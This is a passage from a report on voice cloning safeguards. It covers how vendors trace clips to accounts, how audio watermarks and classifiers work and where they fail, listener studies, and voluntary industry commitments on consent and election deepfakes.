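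A banned person can come back with a new email address and another card. Device identifiers might help a vendor recognise them, but it is unclear how well this works. Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams and how it kept them from returning. Some AI companies do publish a count of bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*. A count like this shows that a company enforces its rules, but nobody can tell whether the bans are effective without knowing how much misuse went unnoticed or how many people returned.

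### Tracing a clip to an account

To find out who made a clip, someone has to identify the service that produced the audio, the service has to find the matching request in its records, and the account behind that request has to lead to a real person.

The Biden robocall is the best-documented case, and the hardest step was the first, linking the audio to ElevenLabs. When Murphy and colleagues at Bloomberg ran the phone recording through ElevenLabs' public classifier, it gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, cleaned up the recording, compared it with samples from more than 100 speech systems, and concluded that it almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs then traced the clip to an account and suspended the user, an unnamed person told Bloomberg. This took less than a week, but voters had already received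 the calls.

This case shows that tracing can work, but the call faked the president's voice in an election year, a state attorney general investigated, and a specialist company analysed the audio. A family that loses its savings to a fraudulent phone call may not even have a recording to analyse.

Governments seem to rarely ask ElevenLabs for information. In June 2026, the company added a statement to its safety page that it had received five government requests for information worldwide in 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives changes to company policies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 requests for user data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI is much larger and sells far more than speech, so its number should be higher. But five in a year is very few for a service with millions of users, especially if voice cloning scams are as common as Hassan's letters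 suggest. Either few of those scams involve ElevenLabs, or investigators rarely identify the tool.

The public evidence that vendors can trace an account after misuse is slightly stronger than the evidence that they can prevent the clone. There is one well-documented case of successful tracing. For prevention, a blocklist stopped clones of five famous people's voices in one test but let Biden's through in another, and there is nothing comparable for private people. If an impostor clones someone's voice from a voicemail greeting, a script filter might catch the scam and a ban might stop the next one, but the most realistic hope is that the vendor can identify the account after the harm is done.

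Tracing misuse to an account depends on the vendor having kept a record. ElevenLabs claimed in early 2024 that it had always been able to trace content to the account that made it. But as of November 2026, under ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*, selected business customers can generate speech without the company storing the text, the audio or the account's email address. ElevenLabs still keeps the voice samples used to make each clone and a note that a request took place, and it can withhold the option from customers it considers risky.

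Other vendors make similar arrangements. Mistral's *Zero data retention* option covers speech generation. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, approved customers can keep their content out of the logs that OpenAI uses to monitor abuse, but they become responsible for ensuring that their users follow the rules. Banks and hospitals have good reason to want this because they handle private information. Under these arrangements, the vendor may have no records to search when a clip turns up.

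Records of a clip can also be deleted. ElevenLabs lets customers delete individual clips and deletes a customer's history when they close their account. Backups last up to 30 days, and moderation logs may keep some information about a deleted clip for longer. A speaker who discovers a clone months later could find that few records remain. ElevenLabs' claim that it can trace all its audio is hard to reconcile with these policies, unless the audio itself carries a mark that identifies the account.

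## Can watermarks and detectors identify cloned speech?

A watermark could link a clip to the vendor that generated it, even after the vendor has deleted its logs. Some vendors now add watermarks, but often present them alongside two other tools that work differently.

An audio watermark is a hidden signal that the vendor adds when generating a clip and that software can detect later. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file, for example under the C2PA standard, that records how the file was made. Classifiers, such as the spoof detectors discussed earlier, analyze the sound itself, so they can check clips from vendors that add neither watermarks nor metadata.

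Metadata can hold the most detail, and its signature shows whether anyone has changed it, but it is also the easiest of the three to lose. A platform can drop it when converting an upload, and a phone call transmits only sound. A watermark is part of the sound, so it can outlast the metadata. According to Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, ElevenLabs hopes to combine the two so that software could use the watermark to reattach lost metadata.

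An unmarked clip could be a real recording or the output of a system that doesn't add watermarks. *PerTh Multimodal* (Meade, 2026) cites research that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI generators. Meade works for Resemble AI, which sells watermarking.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal, from researchers at Meta and two French laboratories, is a common benchmark in independent tests. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe how they trained two neural networks together:

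1. The generator takes a speech waveform $s$ and produces a much quieter waveform $\delta$ of the same length. The marked clip is $s + \delta$.
2. Training penalises the generator when $\delta$ is too loud relative to the speech at the same moment and in the same frequency band. People don't notice a faint sound under a louder one of similar pitch, so the mark can hide there.
3. The training software removes the mark from random stretches of the clip, then applies an edit such as filtering, added noise or MP3 compression.
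4. The detector scores each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio for whether the mark is present. Both networks adjust to reduce its errors, so the generator learns to produce marks that survive editing.

The software averages the scores across a whole clip and flags the clip if the average exceeds 0.5. The individual scores can also locate a short synthetic passage inside a real recording, which matters because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

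San Roman and colleagues tested the detector on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips. Its accuracy was 100% after MP3 compression and 91% after they added white noise, but only 61% after a filter removed low frequencies. The average across all the edits was 96%. However, they chose the best threshold for each edit, which a vendor examining an unknown clip can't do because it doesn't know how the clip was edited.

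They also advise developers to keep the detector's parameters secret, because attackers who have them can remove the watermark with little loss of sound quality. This secrecy makes independent checking harder, since outsiders have to upload clips to the vendor's service and trust the result.

### Does the mark identify an account?

AudioSeal's basic mark only shows that AudioSeal marked the clip. An optional 16-bit code can also identify a model version or a customer, but the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible codes are too few to give every account its own at a service with millions of users.

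Chance matches are another problem. Suppose a vendor has registered 1,000 codes and tries to read one from an unmarked recording. The 16 bits it gets are effectively random, so the chance that they exactly match a registered code is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{65{,}536} \approx 1.5\%$$

Vendors can't require exact matches, though, because noise and compression corrupt some bits. Each bit of Resemble AI's 16-bit watermark is recovered correctly more than 97% of the time under ideal conditions. Meade gives the detection and false-match rates for thresholds of 13, 14 and 15 matching bits. The top row and last column of the table below extend the same calculation, assuming independent errors and randomly chosen codes.

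| Bits that must match | Marked clips recognised | Chance match with one code | Chance match with any of 1,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61% | 0.0015% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 91.8% | 0.03% | 23% |
| 14 | 98.9% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 1% | Almost 100% |

Meade recommends 13 bits as the default. That works for checking a clip against one known code, but it would be useless for picking one customer out of 1,000, because nearly every unmarked recording would match at least one customer's code.

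AudioSeal reduces this problem by testing for the mark separately, so it reads codes only from clips that appear to be marked. It then picks the nearest registered code, even if damage to the audio has corrupted several bits. With 10,000 registered codes, it attributed 11.8% of the clips it detected to the wrong code, averaged over the edits. It found the right code for 56.4% of all the clips. A vendor that relied on the code alone could ban an innocent customer.

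The code also tends to fail before the mark does, so a vendor may know that its system made a clip but not for whom. Meade admits that the 16-bit version of Resemble AI's mark is much less robust than the version that only signals presence, and that accuracy per bit can fall below 80%. At 80%, only about 60% of marked clips would meet the 13-bit threshold. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different mark. After heavy compression, the detector found the mark in 54.6% of clips but recovered the full message in only 4.1%.

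### PerTh and SynthID

Resemble AI also hides its watermark, PerTh, under louder sounds. An encoder adjusts the strength of selected frequencies in the spectrogram, and a decoder looks for the changes. Resemble AI's *PerTh Watermarker* claims close to 100% recovery after ordinary processing but concedes that any watermark can be removed. The company is less careful in *Imperceptible neural watermarking*, which claims that the mark survives "any attacks short of file destruction".

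Meade reports that four kinds of processing consistently weakened the first version's watermark, including added noise, which Meade says is present in most real-world recordings, and low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies. The *PerTh Watermarker* page, however, lists both among the changes after which recovery stays near 100%. That page is undated, so it may describe the rebuilt version from June 2026, for which Meade reports near-perfect results on the company's internal tests.

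Anyone can install Resemble AI's *resemble-perth* package and check a file for the original PerTh watermark. The package can also add the watermark to any recording, so finding it doesn't prove that the speech is synthetic. The newer version of PerTh is for enterprise customers, according to Resemble AI's *Resemble Watermarker*.

Google's SynthID likewise converts audio into a spectrogram, adds a mark and converts the result back into a waveform. Google DeepMind first used the audio version in 2023, on music from its Lyria model. ElevenLabs adopted SynthID in June 2026, starting with speech generated by free users. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the company planned to extend it to all plans and audio products during July, and nothing it generated before June carries the mark.

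Fletcher claims that the mark survives trimming, speed changes and file conversion, and that nobody can copy it onto audio from elsewhere. The announcement says SynthID did well in ElevenLabs' benchmarks but gives no figures. It also says each file gets its own pattern. In principle, the company could use that pattern to trace a clip to an account, but only if it has kept a record linking the pattern to the account. The announcement doesn't say whether the mark itself identifies the account.

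As of 2026, anyone can check a clip for free after signing in to ElevenLabs. However, third-party models offered through ElevenLabs generally don't add its watermark, according to the company's *Audio detector* documentation. The detector also can't read SynthID marks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI, according to an ElevenLabs help page. Google lets people check clips in Gemini, Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, but those tools couldn't yet read ElevenLabs' marks when ElevenLabs wrote *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated by ElevenLabs?* Someone with a suspicious voicemail therefore has to try one company's detector after another, even when the companies use the same technology.

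A detector that recognised every kind of watermark would solve this, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on six kinds of watermark. In two tests on three unfamiliar kinds, using speech in other languages or accents, it recognised only 9% and 31% of the marked clips. After ordinary distortions, it ranked a marked clip above an unmarked one 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

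### Compression, phone lines and room echo

In *SoK* (2025), Wen, Innuganti and colleagues tested nine watermarks against 22 types of distortion in 109 configurations. None survived every distortion. AudioSeal and three others did best under common changes such as MP3 compression, generally recovering at least 70% of their bits. This is modest, since random guessing would recover half. At 70% per bit, a 16-bit code would meet the 13-bit threshold only about a quarter of the time.

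O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, tested whether detectors could find five watermarks at all, using 200 five-second clips of studio-quality speech. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, repeated several of the conditions with 1,000 clips. Both studies measured detection at a threshold where 1% of unmarked clips set off a false alarm. Their results for AudioSeal agree closely:

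| Condition | O'Reilly and colleagues | Juvela |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% |
| Opus compression | 100% | 100% |
| Frequencies above 4 kHz removed | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated room echo | 96% | 81.7% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | 100% | 99.2% at 12 kbps, 62.7% at 6 kbps |
| SpeechTokenizer, a neural codec | 0% | 2.2% |
| Mimi, a neural codec | Not tested | 1.3% |

A codec compresses audio for storage or transmission. A neural codec encodes speech very compactly and uses a neural network to rebuild it, generating plausible detail to replace what it discarded. Watermarks are embedded in details that listeners don't notice, so a neural codec can erase them while the speech still sounds fine. The detection rates in the last two rows are no better, or barely better, than random flagging.

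A watermark can be lost even if an impostor does nothing to remove it. According to *CRAW* (2026), calls and online platforms routinely pass speech through codecs and noise-removal software. O'Reilly and colleagues warn that platforms could accidentally remove marks by adopting low-bitrate neural codecs. The practical effect depends on how many platforms adopt these codecs, since MP3 and Opus did little damage to AudioSeal in either study.

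Even the result for Opus depends on how researchers run the test. In *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026), Opus completely defeated AudioSeal. Different compression settings may explain the conflict, so a watermark that survives Opus in one test may not survive it in another.

Processing can also create false alarms. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) passed audio through the Mimi codec repeatedly. AudioSeal's detection rate fell to 0.2% after one pass, then rose to 22.5% after eight. The rate rose because repeated processing had increased the detector's scores for all audio, not because the watermark had returned. After eight passes, the detector also flagged 10.5% of unmarked clips.

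Developers can train watermarks to survive neural codecs, with some trade-offs. Juvela trained one against Mimi and another codec, which raised detection after Mimi to 83.6%. But detection after simulated room echo was only 25.4%, far below AudioSeal's. In *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), Hu, Sun and colleagues trained a 32-bit mark against EnCodec and raised the share of bits recovered from 78.8% to 97.1%, with some loss of measured sound quality. If bit errors are independent, a detector would still recover all 32 bits correctly only 39% of the time.

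Telephone audio is harder to assess. A traditional phone line carries little above 4 kHz, and AudioSeal survived the removal of higher frequencies in both studies. But a call may also add compression, background noise and room echo, which that filter doesn't reproduce. *CallShield* (2026) points out that AudioSeal works offline on audio sampled 16,000 times a second, twice the rate common on phone lines.

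Re-recording is a serious weakness of watermarks. Wen and colleagues played watermarked clips through a laptop's speaker and recorded them with its microphone. At half a metre, seven of the nine watermarks became nearly unreadable, and at 2.5 and 5 metres, less than 60% of the bits were recovered for most of them. The exact figures are uncertain because they tested only five clips per watermark, but the drop was large. A victim who records a scam call with a second phone could therefore end up with a recording whose watermark can't be read.

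None of these three main studies, by Wen, O'Reilly and Juvela, included PerTh or SynthID, the two watermarks that vendors in this market advertise. Those watermarks might be better or worse than AudioSeal, and for now customers mostly have to rely on the companies' claims.

### Classifiers and other vendors' voices

A classifier can examine unmarked speech, but it may learn the wrong clues. San Roman and colleagues compared the AudioSeal watermark with a classifier for Voicebox, a speech generator from Meta. Both perfectly distinguished Voicebox's output from ordinary recordings. The researchers then replaced the ordinary recordings with real speech that had passed through a vocoder, the final stage of many synthesisers. When Voicebox had generated about 30% of each fake clip, AudioSeal's accuracy stayed at 100%, but the classifier's fell to 70%, apparently because it had learned to recognise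 the vocoder.

ElevenLabs launched its own classifier in 2023, claiming more than 99% accuracy on unmodified ElevenLabs audio. Biometric Update reported at the time that the claimed accuracy fell to 90% after compression or added echo. ElevenLabs' current documentation claims that, on unmodified files, the classifier catches 80% of ElevenLabs clips (recall) and that 99% of the files it flags are from ElevenLabs (precision).

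The tool could be unreliable outside those conditions, as tests on the fake Biden robocall showed. Poynter (2024) got the same 2% score as Bloomberg, but Pindrop reported 84% from the same classifier, possibly using a different copy of the audio. On a help page, ElevenLabs now calls the classifier a legacy tool that works only on speech from its older models. The company's public detector therefore has little ability to identify newer speech that lacks a watermark.

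Michigan Public reported in April 2024 that ElevenLabs claimed its classifier could also recognise other companies' audio. The company's documentation now describes the classifier as predicting whether ElevenLabs made a clip, and gives no accuracy figure for audio from other companies.

Independent, general-purpose classifiers have had mixed results. PolitiFact tested four free tools on the Biden robocall, and only one flagged it. In August 2025, DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* tried three free services on ten clips that were real, synthetic or a mixture of both. Hiya got four right and three wrong, with three inconclusive results. Deepfake Total, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, got seven right and one wrong, with two inconclusive. The third service, DeepFake-O-Meter, ran six models whose scores for a single clip sometimes ranged from 0.1%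 to 99%, and a journalist would have no obvious way to choose between them.

A detector from the same institute did much better in Müller and Choong's listening study. It was 94.5% accurate overall and above 90% on commercial services, but only 83.7% accurate on one common family of newer speech models. The researchers trained it partly on public data, and most of the fakes in the study came from public collections, so its training data may have included some of them. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells its own detector.

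*A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested classifiers on 5,000 clips from each of nine commercial services and found that training them on a carefully weighted variety of sources improved detection, especially of the most realistic voices.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector would struggle to screen phone calls, because most calls are genuine. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 90 of the 100 clones and also flag 999 of the 99,900 real calls. The share of alarms that are correct is

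$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. ElevenLabs' classifier has the same problem, despite the company's 99% precision figure. If half the files in the company's test were ElevenLabs clips, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the rest. At that rate, its precision would be about 9% if one file in every 1,000 were an ElevenLabs clip.

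The same detector is much more useful on clips that somebody already has reason to suspect. If one in five of the clips sent to a fraud investigator were fake, about 96% of the clips it flagged would be fake.

Watermark detectors have false alarms too. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that processes a billion clips a day, where a false alarm rate of 0.1% would send about a million clips to human reviewers. O'Reilly and colleagues note that large services may need an even lower rate. The detection rates in O'Reilly's and Juvela's studies allow ten times as many false alarms as San Roman's example, so a large platform should expect to find fewer marks than the table suggests.

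### Can people hear the difference?

Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study heard pairs of clips and usually judged an ElevenLabs instant clone and the original voice to be the same person. The median listener gave that answer for only 11% of the pairs from two different real people who sounded similar, so listeners were not simply answering "same" every time.

Another group judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and about 60% of the clones, and about a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. They did somewhat better with longer clips and unscripted speech. The clips averaged only about five seconds, whereas the Biden robocall lasted 40 seconds, so a long call might be easier to judge. A poor phone line would presumably make it harder.

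Another study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that listeners couldn't reliably tell clones from real voices, and that they tended to label the clones as human. Müller and Choong instead found growing suspicion of genuine recordings. Both findings can be true, since people who can't hear the difference will mistake some clones for real voices and some real voices for clones. Which mistake is more common may depend on what they expect to hear.

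Practice doesn't seem to help much. Players in Müller and Choong's game were 67% accurate in their first five rounds and 71% accurate after more than 15, even though the game showed them the right answer each time. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't improve their judgements. Telling people to listen carefully for a fake is therefore weak protection against a request for money in a relative's cloned voice.

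### What marking can do for the speaker

A watermark is most useful to a speaker who has found a fake clip and has a good copy of it. If ElevenLabs' detector finds the company's watermark, the speaker has strong evidence that the recording is synthetic, which could matter a great deal to someone accused of saying those words. The speaker also knows which company to complain to, and that company may be able to find the account that made the clip if it has kept the records. A watermark could have saved much of the work in the Biden case by identifying the service used.

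A negative result is inconclusive, because the clip could be real, come from another vendor, or have lost its mark. A positive result doesn't show whether the speaker consented, because an audiobook that clones an author's voice with permission and a fraudster's fake voicemail would carry the same kind of mark if they came from the same service. Metadata could record the speaker's permission, but the vendor would first need reliable evidence of it, which a tick box doesn't provide.

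Marks also don't warn the person who answers a call. Their phone would have to detect the mark during the conversation, but ElevenLabs' public detector works on uploaded files. *CallShield* instead watermarks genuine callers' speech as they talk, so the receiving phone can verify who is calling. That could work against clones from any vendor, but both phones would need the software, and a call from a relative without it would look the same as a call from an impostor.

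## What have the companies promised, and what did they do?

Vendors adopted most of these safeguards voluntarily. Some have also signed joint commitments or made their own public promises, which outsiders can compare with what they did. Two joint commitments directly concern cloned voices, and neither requires a cloning service to verify that the speaker has consented.

### The Partnership on AI's framework

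Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, media organisations and civil society groups, published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* in February 2023. The framework has separate recommendations for those who build the tools, those who make the content and those who distribute it.

The main recommendation on consent is that people who make the content should tell their audience how they "received informed consent from the subject(s)", except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work. Broadcasters and other publishers should also make sure that the person depicted has agreed to distribution.

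A cloning vendor counts as a builder. Builders should publish an acceptable use policy, try to enforce it, and "make best efforts" to add hidden marks such as watermarks or provenance metadata. A vendor with only a tick box could claim to follow this advice.

According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework*, the framework's launch partners included OpenAI, Respeecher, and two companies that make talking video avatars, Synthesia and D-ID. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and LOVO, the four companies that relied on a tick box in Consumer Reports' 2025 test, are in neither group.

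Nobody checks whether companies comply with the framework, because Partnership on AI said at the outset that it would not audit or certify anyone. Supporters instead contribute a yearly case study of their own practice. Respeecher says it built the framework into its technology to ensure consent, and in June 2024 it did require a signed agreement. But Respeecher sells to film studios, so it would probably have needed contracts anyway. The framework may have attracted companies that were already careful more than it changed how companies behave.

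Partnership on AI went further on consent in June 2025. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) drew recommendations from 18 supporters' case studies in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*. They advise seeking consent even for publicly available data, especially when it involves a real person's likeness, and consulting relatives or estates when the person is dead. Seeking consent for public data is closer to what a speaker needs, since an impostor can clone a voice from a public video. They also recommend regular compliance reports, but only ask organisations to "consider" outside verification for high-stakes uses.

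### The AI Elections Accord

Less than a month after the fake Biden robocall, technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. In the accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), they pledged to take eight steps "through 2024" against deceptive AI content about elections, including faked voices of candidates.

The signatories promised to work "toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI-generated audio, video and images. They did not promise anything about speakers' consent. The accord also excludes models intended mainly for business customers, so it may not cover some of the voice cloning that vendors sell through developer interfaces.

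The Munich Security Conference's page on the accord lists 27 signatories. ElevenLabs is the only voice cloning specialist among them, although Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also develop speech models. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test three months later, ElevenLabs was the only signatory among the six companies and the only one to block any clips. But ElevenLabs had a stronger reason to act than the accord, because somebody had just used its software to fake the president's voice.

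The accord has no audit either. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed it a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Signatories could report progress in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, in an update on the accord's website, or in response to a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half responded to either of the other two. The Brennan Center accepted what companies reported and used each company's best rating from the three.

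ElevenLabs responded all three times, though slowly at first. Senator Warner wrote to the company in May 2024, and an early version of his August press release, carried in Augusta Free Press' *Sen. Warner expresses disappointment with tech companies to identify AI misuse*, lists ElevenLabs among the companies that had not replied. The version now online, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), lists it among those that had. In it, Warner complained that companies had been vague about enforcement and that few gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it.

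In the Brennan Center's company ratings (2025), ElevenLabs met six commitments, partly met the one on transparency, and did not meet the one on public awareness. These ratings are unreliable because they can be too high or too low. ElevenLabs got full marks for assessing its models' risks partly because it monitored what customers generated, which is a different activity. Its "not met" rating on public awareness may only mean that it didn't mention the subject, since that rating also covers companies that provided no information, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

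A month after this fairly good result, Consumer Reports found that ElevenLabs required only a ticked box to clone an employee's voice. Both findings can be correct, because ElevenLabs had not promised in the accord to check for consent.

### New requests before the 2026 elections

The accord's steps ran only to the end of 2024, and the signatories don't appear to have agreed on a successor. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked 17 companies, including ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Synthesia, for a new public commitment before that year's US midterm elections (Warner, 2026; Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

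Senator Warner asked companies that sell generative AI to attach provenance signals to everything their products make, and to require the same of businesses that resell those products. This would address part of the problem with resellers such as HighLevel. He also asked for staff to look for impersonation campaigns and contact the victims promptly, which could help speakers who don't know their voices have been cloned. His requests did not include a consent check before cloning.

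It is unclear whether ElevenLabs made the public commitment that Warner wanted, but it did publish an account of its election safeguards before Brazil's October vote. Individual companies made other changes in 2026, including ElevenLabs' new watermark and Speechify's single-use phrase. The European code on marking AI content is also voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with a law.

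### What the companies' own rules covered

Most vendors also have written rules for customers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate compiled the rules of the six tools it tested in May 2024, so its results show how much the vendors enforced those rules at the time.

| Tool | Banned cloning or impersonation without consent | Banned misleading content | Banned election content | Clips blocked, out of 40 |
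|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25 |
| Veed | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Descript | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Speechify | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Invideo AI | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| PlayHT | No | No | No | 0 |

Veed had some of the strictest rules. It prohibited using its text-to-speech feature to make statements about politics, yet it voiced every false political statement the researchers typed.

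The wording of a rule can also leave gaps. ElevenLabs and Speechify had almost identical bans on "deceptive or misleading voice clones" made without the speaker's explicit consent. Read literally, these bans didn't cover a clone made without consent if it deceived nobody, such as one used in an openly labelled advertisement. Descript more broadly prohibited any attempt to clone a speaker who had not consented.

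### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI developed a voice cloning model called Voice Engine in late 2022 and chose not to release it widely. The model can clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech without fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company first used it for a few preset voices based on professional actors. These appeared in ChatGPT in September 2023 and in a product for developers that November.

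A small group of partners began testing custom voices in late 2023. In OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on 29 March, the company explained that it was holding back a wider release because of the potential for misuse, a particular concern in an election year. It set four main conditions for partners:

- They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right.
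- They needed the original speaker's explicit and informed consent.
- They could not let individual users create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. One hospital group restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video recorded for a school project. The third condition was probably the most important safeguard, because it kept out anonymous self-service customers, who cause most of the difficulty elsewhere.

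OpenAI also proposed a standard for the rest of the industry. It argued that any broad release of the technology should include a check that the speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

In June 2024, Voice Engine was still not widely available, and OpenAI was restricting its new GPT-4o model to preset voices. By late 2026, the company was selling custom voices made from recordings, subject to the sales approval and spoken consent statement described earlier. Customers can't use OpenAI's zero-retention option when they create a voice, so the company should at least have a record of who made it. OpenAI does not mention Voice Engine in its documentation for custom voices, and these voices may run on a different model.

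OpenAI has therefore met the first half of its own standard, to the extent that a recorded statement can meet it. The second half, a no-go list, is harder to judge because the documentation doesn't mention one. OpenAI may have a list that it doesn't describe, or it may not consider a product that requires sales approval a broad release. Voices made from written descriptions don't require that approval, and the documentation doesn't mention a no-go list for them either.

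### Promises kept, broken and too vague to test

After the abuse of early 2023, ElevenLabs claimed that it could trace any generated audio to a user, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. It has kept this promise at least once. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that the company traced the Biden audio to a user and banned the account. ElevenLabs' zero-retention option makes the promise harder to keep for some customers.

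OpenAI's promise about speaker authentication also counts as kept so far. The company did not sell custom voices more widely until it had a consent check, and it still limits who can buy them.

The clearest broken promise is ElevenLabs' marketing claim, quoted earlier, that only the customer can authorise their clone. An impostor can tick the box for an instant clone. On its safety page, ElevenLabs promises "technological verification" only for professional cloning, which matches its documented procedure.

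Other statements are too vague to judge as kept or broken. In 2023, ElevenLabs was considering full identity checks and manual review of every cloning request. It introduced neither for ordinary customers, but it had only promised to look into them. The accord's goal, to research, invest in "and/or" deploy reasonable precautions, is also vague. In May 2024, ElevenLabs' software produced convincing fakes of Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, but a company with a blocklist for two countries could still argue that it had met that goal.

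Veed's promise to block well-known politicians and celebrities is specific enough to test in an afternoon, but it remains untested.

### Senator Hassan's letters

On 16 April 2026, Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and Veed as part of an investigation into scams. Besides the questions mentioned earlier, she asked whether the companies require live recordings for cloning and, if not, why not. She also asked whether customers have to explain why they want a clone, how the companies prevent the cloning of children's voices, and whether their contracts specify who is liable for misuse.

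In a general statement to the press, an ElevenLabs spokesperson cited "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on celebrities' voices and a mixture of automated and human review, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*. LOVO, Speechify and Veed did not immediately comment. Axios noted that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing.

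Neither Hassan nor the companies appear to have published formal replies as of early December 2026, though the companies may have answered privately. Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee, set no deadline. By contrast, Senator Warner's office posted 20 companies' answers to Warner's letters online in 2024. But those companies had signed a public accord that included a promise of transparency, and ElevenLabs was the only one of the four companies Hassan wrote to that had signed it.

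Several basic figures therefore remain unknown for all four companies:

- how many people have tried to clone a voice without consent, and how many attempts they made
- how many of those attempts the company caught before the clone existed, and how many only afterwards
- how often users have tried to clone public figures, and how often they succeeded
- how many users the company has banned for scams

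The Brennan Center faulted ElevenLabs in February 2025 for not publishing its removals of deceptive election content. In November 2026, the company's safety page described its safeguards but still gave no counts of misuse.

A company has a reason to keep these figures private. If ElevenLabs announced that it had caught 50,000 attempts to clone a voice without consent, it would look more dangerous than a competitor that had never counted. Publishing them would be much less risky if every vendor had to report the same figures.

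### Are voluntary rules worth having?

The best argument for voluntary rules is that companies can adopt them quickly. ElevenLabs' blocklist and the accord both appeared within weeks of the Biden robocall. A legislature could hardly have written and passed a law in that time. Warner called the voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute" for federal legislation, but also counted them among the few meaningful protections in place before the 2026 midterms.

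Voluntary rules can also spread good practice. ElevenLabs started using the term "no-go voices" in February 2024, OpenAI recommended a "no-go voice list" in March, and Veed announced its own block in June. Speechify's single-use phrase resembles the kind of speaker check OpenAI had called for two years earlier. These similarities don't prove that one company copied another, but customers, journalists and senators can ask companies to meet a standard once it is published.

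The main objection to voluntary rules is that they bind only the companies that sign. The Center for Countering Digital Hate argues that without binding standards for the whole industry, companies will take bigger risks to get ahead of competitors. OpenAI's decision to hold back its Voice Engine model gives this argument some support, because OpenAI gave up sales while impostors still had plenty of other tools. In June 2024, while the model was being held back, anyone could clone a voice on Speechify for free. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now lets customers clone a voice in its web console from a clip of up to two minutes.

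No vendor has published figures on customers who left because of a consent check, so it is uncertain how much business a careful company loses. Some customers probably prefer a strict check. A film studio doesn't want a dispute with an actor over a stolen voice, and a speaker who earns money from a clone wants to keep impostors out. The disadvantage of a strict check is likely to be greatest in cheap instant cloning, where convenience matters most.

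Outside pressure may explain some voluntary improvements. Speechify relied on self-attestation through two years of published criticism. It then made its spoken phrase compulsory for developers within months of Hassan's letter and the Consumer Federation's complaint, although it may have planned the change earlier.

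## Is a vendor legally liable for a weak check?

A vendor may not be legally liable for a weak consent check, and no American court appears to have ruled directly on the question. Voice actors have sued two cloning companies, but over voices that the companies themselves put on sale. The Consumer Federation's complaint about Speechify concerns a failed check, but it is only a request for regulators to act.

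### Unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Unfairness and deception are separate tests, so a consent check can pass one and fail the other.

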